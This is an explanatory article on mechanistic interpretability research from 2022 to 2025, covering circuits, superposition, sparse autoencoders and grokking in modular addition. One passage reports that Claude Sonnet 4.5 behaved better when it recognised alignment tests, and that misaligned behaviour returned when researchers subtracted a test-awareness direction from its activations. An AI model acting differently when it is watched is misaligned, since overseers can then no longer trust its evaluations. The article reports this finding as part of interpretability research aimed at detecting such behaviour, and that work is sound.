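# Mechanistic interpretability on the Alignment Forum, January to March 2023

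## The field in late 2022 and Neel Nanda's list of open problems

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm the network runs. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they mean because no engineer chose them. Developers choose a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and the result is a program that works but that nobody can explain line by line.

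Only a small community worked on mechanistic interpretability in late 2022. Much of its discussion took place on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, posted a long series there from late December 2022 into January 2023, titled *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The series listed problems for people who had never done research in the field to try, but reading it requires some of the field's vocabulary.

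### Inside a transformer

Most of the problems concern transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At every position in the text that vector passes through the layers of the network as the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after $\ell$ layers is

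$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ holds the initial vectors and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central to the whole enterprise, and it is easy to see why. The network turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Since the vector is a sum, a researcher can work out roughly how much each component raised or lowered the score of the right answer.

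The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. It compares the query with the key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$ by computing $q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. It converts the results into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at position $t$. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies from there.

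The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. MLPs hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters, and in 2022 researchers could explain very little of what they did.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is Python code. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, whose axes are the activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry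 out an identifiable computation.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output to see how the network's behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input chosen at random, and the choice can change the conclusion. Activation patching is a more delicate intervention, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another to find out what information it carries. Nanda gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks the same about Babe Ruth, and during the second run overwrites one chunk of the network with its activations from the first. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carried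 the fact. Neuroscientists cannot do this because they cannot rerun a brain with only one thing changed.

Patching can also mislead. If an attention head responds only when two conditions both hold, patching in just one of them changes nothing, and a careless researcher will conclude that the condition is irrelevant.

### Two circuits that researchers could explain

Induction heads were the best-known success. Text repeats itself, so given the sequence A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, including Nanda, worked out how a transformer with two layers and no MLPs makes this prediction, which requires two attention heads working together. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. In the second layer, the induction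 head at the second B computes a query that matches positions containing this information. It finds C, copies it, and raises its score as the next token.

As Barez and colleagues recount, ablating induction heads in attention-only models damages in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The heads also form abruptly during training, at the moment when in-context learning sharply improves. Nanda later ran the same code on 40 different models and charted the induction heads in them. He cautioned that heads in large models often do other things as well, and that a head that behaves like an induction head does not necessarily work by the mechanism above.

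The second example came from a small but real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. In late 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues, working with the research organisation Redwood Research, studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads, with some help from induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name.

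When the researchers ablated an important name mover in the same circuit, other heads in later layers partly made up for the loss. Because of these backup heads, a component can matter a great deal yet seem dispensable when someone removes it. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and nobody quite knew why.

Whether a circuit is "understood" is therefore a matter of degree. Circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also points out that finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour does not establish that it is the only one that does.

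### The list

Nanda opened the series with a guide to getting started and an introduction, then wrote nine posts, one for each category of problem. Each of the nine explained why he cared about the area, gave practical advice and resources, and listed the problems. The series title gives the number of problems as 200. The online tracking document that volunteers later built, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 entries.

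| Category | Entries | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Neurons and heads in models of one to four layers |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Circuits in real language models such as GPT-2 Small |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Small models trained on tasks such as sorting or addition |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | How networks pack many features into few dimensions |
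| Training dynamics | 38 | How circuits form, and what fine-tuning does to them |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | Where current methods break, and software for finding circuits |
| Image models | 18 | Extending the early work on image classifiers |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Agents that learn from reward, including game players |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | What individual neurons respond to |

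The larger number comes partly from splitting single questions across several rows. For example, one question about patching ten adjacent layers at a time occupies three rows. The entries also vary in how substantial they are, and many of the 63 in the last category are brief suggestions to look for a certain kind of neuron, such as one that responds to LaTeX commands.

Nanda graded the problems by difficulty from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks. Beginners can also attempt B problems, but these are substantial projects that take several weeks or more. C problems are harder or vaguer and could take up to a two- or three-month internship. D problems are ambitious ideas that someone would first have to turn into a plan. He called the estimates rough guesses and often gave a range.

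Nanda's A problems included checking whether the earlier heads in the indirect-object circuit have backups of their own, which takes little more than ablating them and measuring the effect. Under B, he proposed reverse-engineering a small transformer trained to add five-digit numbers, and asked if its method resembles the one he had found for modular addition. One C problem was to explain how language models recall facts in terms of particular heads or neurons, since earlier work had localised this only coarsely. One D problem concerned scaling laws, the smooth curves along which language models improve as developers enlarge them. Nanda wanted evidence for or against the idea that this smoothness may be an average over many small, sudden changes.

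Nanda also supplied tools. His software library, TransformerLens, loads many open GPT-style models into a common format, so a researcher can read or edit any activation in a few lines of code and repeat an analysis on another model by changing the model's name. His website Neuroscope displays the passages of text that most strongly activate each neuron in several models. Much of the field's appeal was that a newcomer could do real work on a tiny model, or on one that somebody else had already trained, and get results quickly enough to learn from mistakes.

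### Basic science before automation

The exercises reflected a view about the order in which the field should do things. Nanda's motive was safety. A genuinely helpful system and one that deceives its users may give the same answers, and he argued that nobody could tell sufficiently capable systems apart without examining how they arrive at those answers. The models that matter for this purpose are the largest ones, and inspecting individual attention heads does not scale to hundreds of billions of parameters, which raises the question of why the field should not go straight to automated methods.

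He replied that there was almost nothing to test such methods on. He counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models. Researchers can check an automated tool only by seeing whether it recovers circuits already known from manual work, and three is a poor sample. He thought it plausible that the field should wait until it had at least 20 varied circuits before concentrating on automation. These would serve as something like training data for techniques. Researchers would develop methods that worked on known circuits, use them to look for new ones, verify those by hand, and repeat. He thought that people who skipped this manual work were liable to fool themselves, but automation remained the goal. He guessed that the realistic way to understand superhuman systems was to hand more and more of the work to weaker AI systems that people already understood.

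The argument is good as a claim about evidence but weaker as a forecast, because it relies on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. The main support for that was one striking case, induction heads, which researchers found first in a two-layer toy model and then in every model they checked. The plan also needed time, and Nanda did not estimate how long 20 circuits would take.

### What became of the problems

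Jay Bailey, a reader, soon put the problems in a table so that he could see them all in one place and sort them by difficulty, and Nanda linked to it from his posts. Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has one column for finished work and another for people who have started something. Another volunteer, Kunvar, later made the tracking document from it. On 20 July 2023 somebody opened a play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), and noted that 12 problems had any existing work listed, which is under four per cent of the 339.

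By September 2025 the record had grown, and about 19 of the first 98 problems in the spreadsheet had a link to completed or related work. Roughly a third of the algorithmic problems had such a link, as did about one in six of the problems on circuits in real models. None of the 23 problems on toy language models had one, though Nanda had graded most of them as suitable for beginners. The tasks people finished, or at least reported, seem to have been those with a known right answer.

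Five-digit addition is among the successes. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a one-layer transformer on it and found that the network processes the digits in parallel, using different procedures for different positions. The spreadsheet also links to research that identified attention heads that output the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", and it has entries for sorting short lists and for factual recall.

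None of these tallies measures how much of the list people solved. Volunteers had to report their own work in a comment and wait for approval, so work by researchers who had never heard of the spreadsheet is missing from it. The two records also disagree, since the tracking document, which the market's creator planned to use, lacks the addition result. That document also has blanks beside two problems that well-known research from 2023 clearly fits. Nanda had asked whether GPT-3 could spot what the texts that activate a neuron have in common, and OpenAI researchers published a method in which a language model writes such explanations. He had also suggested building on Arthur Conmy's early work on finding circuits automatically, which Conmy and colleagues did with a program that deletes connections one after another and keeps only those the behaviour depends on. Barez and colleagues discuss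 both methods as standard parts of the toolkit. The tallies also overcount, because some of the links lead to hackathon projects or to what their own contributors call partial solutions.

By July 2024 Nanda had stopped recommending the list. He added a note to the introduction saying that the list was fairly out of date and, for example, did not mention sparse autoencoders, which had by then become one of the field's main interests. These are networks that split activations into many features, of which few are active at once. Nanda hoped to write a second version of the list one day.

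The nearest thing to a successor was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as the volunteers' tracking document but little else in common with it. The contributors, who include Nanda and Conmy, come from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and other institutions. They wrote for the research community at large. Their problems include the conceptual foundations of the methods and what the methods are good for, which are questions too hard for a beginner to settle in two weeks.

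### From reverse engineering to one tool among several

Nanda had meanwhile moved to Google DeepMind, where he came to lead the mechanistic interpretability team. In the interview with Wiblin, he said his expectations had shifted from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer saw a way to understand advanced models well enough to certify them as safe through interpretability alone. Even if researchers understand 90 per cent of a model, deception may be in the other 10 per cent. He wanted to combine several imperfect safeguards, and he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations.

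He also gave an example of how easy it is to be overconfident about good work. Researchers in David Bau's group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, as though the fact itself had changed. But the edit may only have added a much stronger new association while leaving the old one in place. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower in passing and then asks where Barack Obama was born, such a model may answer "Rome". At least two explanations therefore fitted the original results, and if the edit had only added an association, similar edits might fail to delete dangerous knowledge from a model.

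Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the change official around the start of December 2025. The team said it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering and would work on whatever seemed most likely to help with the arrival of artificial general intelligence, whether or not it looked like interpretability. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal on future ones.

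The post's leading example came from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that signalled a test and one that did not, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda (2025) said that subtracting one vector had worked and that years of ambitious reverse engineering had contributed essentially nothing to the result.

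Some of the reasons for the pivot go back to the 2022 list, where Nanda had presented backup heads as an intriguing puzzle for beginners. In 2025 Google DeepMind listed the same phenomenon, which it called self-repair, among the obstacles to full reverse engineering, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. The contrast is sharper on basic science. The team now said it was sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, and it advised researchers to limit curiosity-driven exploration to a fixed period before looking for a task to validate it. Its own target was two weeks, though it expected the best length to vary between researchers. The fear of fooling oneself is common to both periods, but Nanda's remedy changed from a stock of thoroughly understood circuits in 2022 to a practical test that a method could fail by 2025.

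Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that demanding a route to impact in advance steers people away from important discoveries, and asked what would have happened to Newton or Darwin if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Someone replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental work. Another commenter, a long-time sceptic, thought the disappointment had been foreseeable.

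The Newton comparison is less damaging than it sounds, since the DeepMind team left room for exploration and said ambitious reverse engineering was worth continuing as one bet among several. Barez and colleagues compare Nanda's position with Leo Gao's, which more directly challenges what partial understanding can achieve. Gao argued in 2025 that only a comprehensive account of a model's computation can rule out hidden failures, and that the field should start with loose measures of success and tighten them as methods improve. He accepts that present tools fall far short, so he and Nanda agree on most of the facts. They disagree about whether this shortfall is a reason to keep going or to spend the effort elsewhere.

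## Anthropic's follow-ups on superposition

A comprehensive account of a network would have to start from a list of the features it represents. If every neuron responded to one feature, a researcher could make that list by going through the neurons, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They used a toy model, a very small network trained on a simple task to study one phenomenon. Because they had invented the features, they could see exactly where the trained network represented each one. In early 2023 Anthropic followed the paper with two short notes, one on memorisation and one on an oddity in the residual stream.

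### Five features in two dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

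Without the ReLU, the best strategy is to keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. Any further feature would overlap with those already there, and the interference would outweigh the benefit of including it. With the ReLU, the benefit can outweigh the interference when features are sparse, meaning that they are usually zero. Given two dimensions and five equally important features that are each active 5 per cent of the time, the network arranges the features' directions as a regular pentagon.

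Suppose feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0. Reading $h$ along the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours, which are 72° away, and about −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative offset can remove the 0.31s as well, and slightly longer direction vectors make up for how much the offset lowers feature 1. When a neighbour is also active, the raw reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) works out for the same pentagon. The network tolerates such errors because they are rare.

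Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (W_i \cdot W_k)^2}.$$

The more other features overlap with feature $i$, the larger the sum and the lower the score. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature that shares a dimension with one other pointing the opposite way scores 1/2, and a feature at a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these, and features jumped from one fraction to another during training. The researchers suspected that such tidy geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) later proved that features must form such groups if the network is using all its capacity.

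The experiment showed that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the polysemantic neurons in language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a network's feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with its neurons, the neurons will respond to several features.

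### Storing, computing and coincidence

Nanda's problem list distinguishes two possible roles for superposition. In bottleneck superposition, the network compresses features it already has to pass them through a narrow space, as in the toy model. Nanda thought this had to be happening in the residual stream, because GPT-2 Small can distinguish the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary with a stream of only 768 dimensions. In neuron superposition, an MLP layer computes more new features than it has neurons. Nanda considered this the more important problem and was much more confused about it, since nonlinear functions make interference worse.

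In the 2022 paper's one example of neuron superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 inputs. The straightforward method, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, uses two neurons per input, so it would need 200. When the inputs were sparse enough, the networks found useful approximations for more inputs than they had neurons. In later theoretical work, Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

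Nanda also distinguishes two kinds of interference between features A and B that share a direction. In alternating interference, only one feature is present and the network must determine which. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must recover both. If A and B are independent and each occurs 1 per cent of the time, exactly one is present in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2 per cent, of cases, and both are present in $0.01^2$, or 0.01 per cent. The toy models mostly learned to handle alternating interference and failed at simultaneous interference, which added almost nothing to their loss because it is about 200 times rarer.

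That sum depends on the features being independent, and real features often are not. For example, an image that contains fur is likely to contain ears. Elhage and colleagues also tested features that are not independent. Where there was room, their networks gave perpendicular directions to features that occur together, so that they did not interfere, and let features that never occur together overlap.

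### When the network memorises

The 2022 models always trained on fresh examples, so they did not need to memorise any. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, published on 5 January 2023, Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same network on limited datasets. They were thinking of language models that recite passages word for word. Reserving a neuron for each passage would be very wasteful, and because two passages never occur at once, they are ideal candidates for superposition.

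The researchers used inputs with 10,000 features, each zero 99.9 per cent of the time, so an average example had ten active features. They scaled every example to length one, gave the network two hidden dimensions, and trained it for 50,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step. They then varied the number of examples, $T$.

With few examples, the feature directions looked like a mess. The picture became clear when the researchers plotted the hidden vectors $h_i$ of the training examples instead, because these formed a regular polygon with $T$ corners. The network was treating each example as if it were a feature. To track this, they applied the earlier measure to examples:

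$$D_{X_i} = \frac{(h_i \cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} (h_i \cdot h_k)^2}.$$

For a polygon in two dimensions this should equal $2/T$, and on small datasets it did. On large datasets the network learned real features, putting five of them in a pentagon and largely ignoring the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, neither the examples nor the features had much dimensionality, and the test loss (the error on unseen examples) rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. The rise remained after averaging over four random datasets of each size and also appeared in networks with more hidden dimensions.

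Anthropic had invited outsiders to check the results. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three regimes, though his networks began to learn real features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could say why. Penalising large weights more heavily did not change that threshold, but changing how often features occurred did. Networks trained on data of very different sparsity all learned features once each feature had occurred about ten times. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used 1,000 features that were each ten times as common, and the bump came at datasets a tenth of the size, as expected from Jermyn's result. Hobbhahn posted further replications on the forum, which also showed double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

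In one experiment, Jermyn included the same example five times in a dataset of 30,000 examples. The network learned four general features and put the repeated example where the fifth would have gone. A memorised example can therefore share the same two dimensions with general features. Someone searching a model for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger, might have to distinguish a memorised example's direction from an unusual mixture of ordinary features.

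The middle regime worried the Anthropic team because it might have been a kind of representation that features in superposition could not describe. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan reported that it was an artefact. Optimising a network with two hidden dimensions is hard, and training had failed to find the best solution. When they tried a range of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the general solution abruptly became better. Above about 1,000 examples, the network could no longer keep them all separate, so it memorised clusters of similar ones.

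This kept the theory intact but changed the interpretation of the January results. The original networks had switched to general features at several thousand examples, far fewer than 500,000, so they generalised even though memorising would have fitted the training data better. At the original sparsity, each feature appears about 500 times in 500,000 examples. Jermyn's figure of ten occurrences seems to describe when training happens to find the general features rather than when they become the best solution.

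### Outliers in the residual stream

The other note, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 16 March 2023), began with an observation by the researcher Tim Dettmers. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found this puzzling because the coordinates should be arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. A large feature should therefore spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. If some coordinates stand out, the stream has a "privileged basis", and something must have caused it.

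The team studied a model with 200 million parameters, whose activations had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates showed outliers. As a general test, the team used kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve, the distribution that randomly chosen directions should produce. The model's values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the activations.

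They then went through the suspects:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, depends slightly on the choice of coordinates. The team trained a model with a version that does not, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss.
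- Precision might still matter during training. The team trained a model that applied one fixed rotation whenever a layer read from the stream and reversed it whenever the layer wrote back. It learned as well as the ordinary model. The stream's kurtosis was now about 3, while the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computing.

In another model each layer had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished, so they seem to build up when many layers share the same coordinates. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the standard optimiser, which turns the results of each training step into changes to the weights. Adam scales the change to each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates. They did not run the obvious test of training without Adam.

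Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus later tested whether Adam causes a privileged basis, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero without it. Adam needed about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss, which helps explain why developers use it despite this effect. The result is convincing for a small model, though Caples and Neuhaus did not establish exactly how Adam aligns features with the coordinates.

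### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues had seen three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that lack it, decode it afterwards, or combine the two. The first is easy in a toy model but probably expensive in a real one, which gains a great deal from the extra features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) the company's researchers said they were concentrating on decoding. Others had already tried a simple method for it. In late 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, trained a second network to rebuild activations $h$ from a longer list $z$:

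$$z = \text{ReLU}(Eh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz, \qquad L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The columns of $D$ are the candidate feature directions. The last term penalises active entries, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from only a few directions. On artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, it recovered almost all the true directions, even with up to eight times as many candidates as it needed. On a small language model, the researchers could not tell whether it had worked.

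Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and this remains a difficulty for the method. In May 2023, Anthropic's researchers asked how anyone could know the right number of candidate features, since too many might split one feature into several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) nevertheless used autoencoders with up to 256 candidates per neuron to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Anthropic did the same in May 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Summarising the evidence, Barez and colleagues write that many such features are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour.

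In 2025, researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones built on raw activations. They used 113 datasets, including one for predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. On average, plain logistic regression did better in every setting they tried. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that weren't in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A probe on about 20 autoencoder features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Even a linear probe did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about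 harmful intent. In March 2025 the team deprioritized fundamental work on autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also casts doubt on the earlier evidence. In artificial data, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance. Autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained ones, and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

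The recovery figure is less decisive, because artificial tests are sensitive to their settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment in which recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when the autoencoder kept 50 active features per input instead of 20. More fundamentally, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, in which case recovering a list of directions would not be enough.

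Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are weak for acting on known concepts but strong for discovering unknown ones. That fits the 2025 failures, where researchers could name the concept in advance and train a probe on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had one success at discovering something unknown, when their autoencoders exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

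## How a small transformer learned modular addition

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, but they can try to work out a model's whole computation if its task is simple enough. In the best-known attempt from this period, they studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the answer is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

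The task was interesting because of grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had first reported. A network trained on some of the possible sums soon gets all of those right but fails on the rest. If training continues, it abruptly starts to get the unseen sums right much later. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) posted an explanation, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum on 15 August. Tom Lieberum had reproduced grokking in a very simple transformer and noticed that its activations were periodic, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm behind the periodicity. Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt joined them to turn the post into a paper. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came out on 12 January, with more thorough tests, and repeats the analysis on many other networks.

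### Adding numbers as angles

The main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It takes $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The researchers trained it on a random 30 per cent of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. They used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that weights stay large only where they reduce the loss.

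If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. Going past 112 leads back to 0, so the addition is automatically modulo 113. The network uses several such circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On the circle with frequency $k$, each number is $k$ places after the previous one, so $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

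The first step is to look up $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. This is easy, because the network has a separate vector for each input number and can store any values it likes there. The second step combines them. With $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, it uses the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
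$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

These are the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. Computing them is the hard part, since a network adds easily but has no direct way to multiply two inputs. In the third step, the network compares the result with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

Here $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the output weights can hold, so a weighted sum is enough. The logit for $c$ is roughly the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

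For the sum 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at −31.9°. The angles add up to 38.2°, the angle of the correct answer, 17. But 25 is only 3.2° away, at 35.0°, and the cosine of that difference gives it a score of 0.998, barely below the score of 1 for 17. The trained network widens the gap by using five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how much each frequency adds to the scores of three candidate answers, ignoring the somewhat different coefficients the network gives the five cosines.

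| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

Frequency 35 is enough to rule out the answer 25. It does little against 33, which ties with 1 as the strongest wrong answer, but the other frequencies keep 33's total to about half of the right answer's.

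### The evidence

Nanda noticed that the weights had a periodic structure and worked backwards to this algorithm, rather than guessing it first and then looking for it. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are appreciably large in the vectors for the input numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those. It is hard to see why a network that worked in some unrelated way would use so few frequencies.

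The map from neurons to logits has the same structure. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. When they measured the neurons' activations along those directions, multiples of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variance.

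The multiplication in the second step seems to happen partly in two of the attention heads and partly in the neurons' ReLUs. In those two heads, the attention weight is a wave in $a$ and $b$, and it multiplies values that are waves of the same frequency. The other two heads appear only to amplify the input waves.

Ablation is a stronger test than fitting curves. The intact network's loss on unseen pairs is about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, while uniform guessing among 113 answers would give about 4.7. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. When they kept those directions and removed everything else, the loss halved, so the rest was slightly harmful. Four more networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Removing or isolating those frequencies in the logits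 gave similar results.

This is very good evidence that the answer comes from a few frequencies and that the logits are close to a sum of cosines, but weaker evidence about exactly how the network multiplies. Causal scrubbing, which resamples everything an explanation treats as irrelevant, would be a stricter test of how the multiplication works.

### What happens during training

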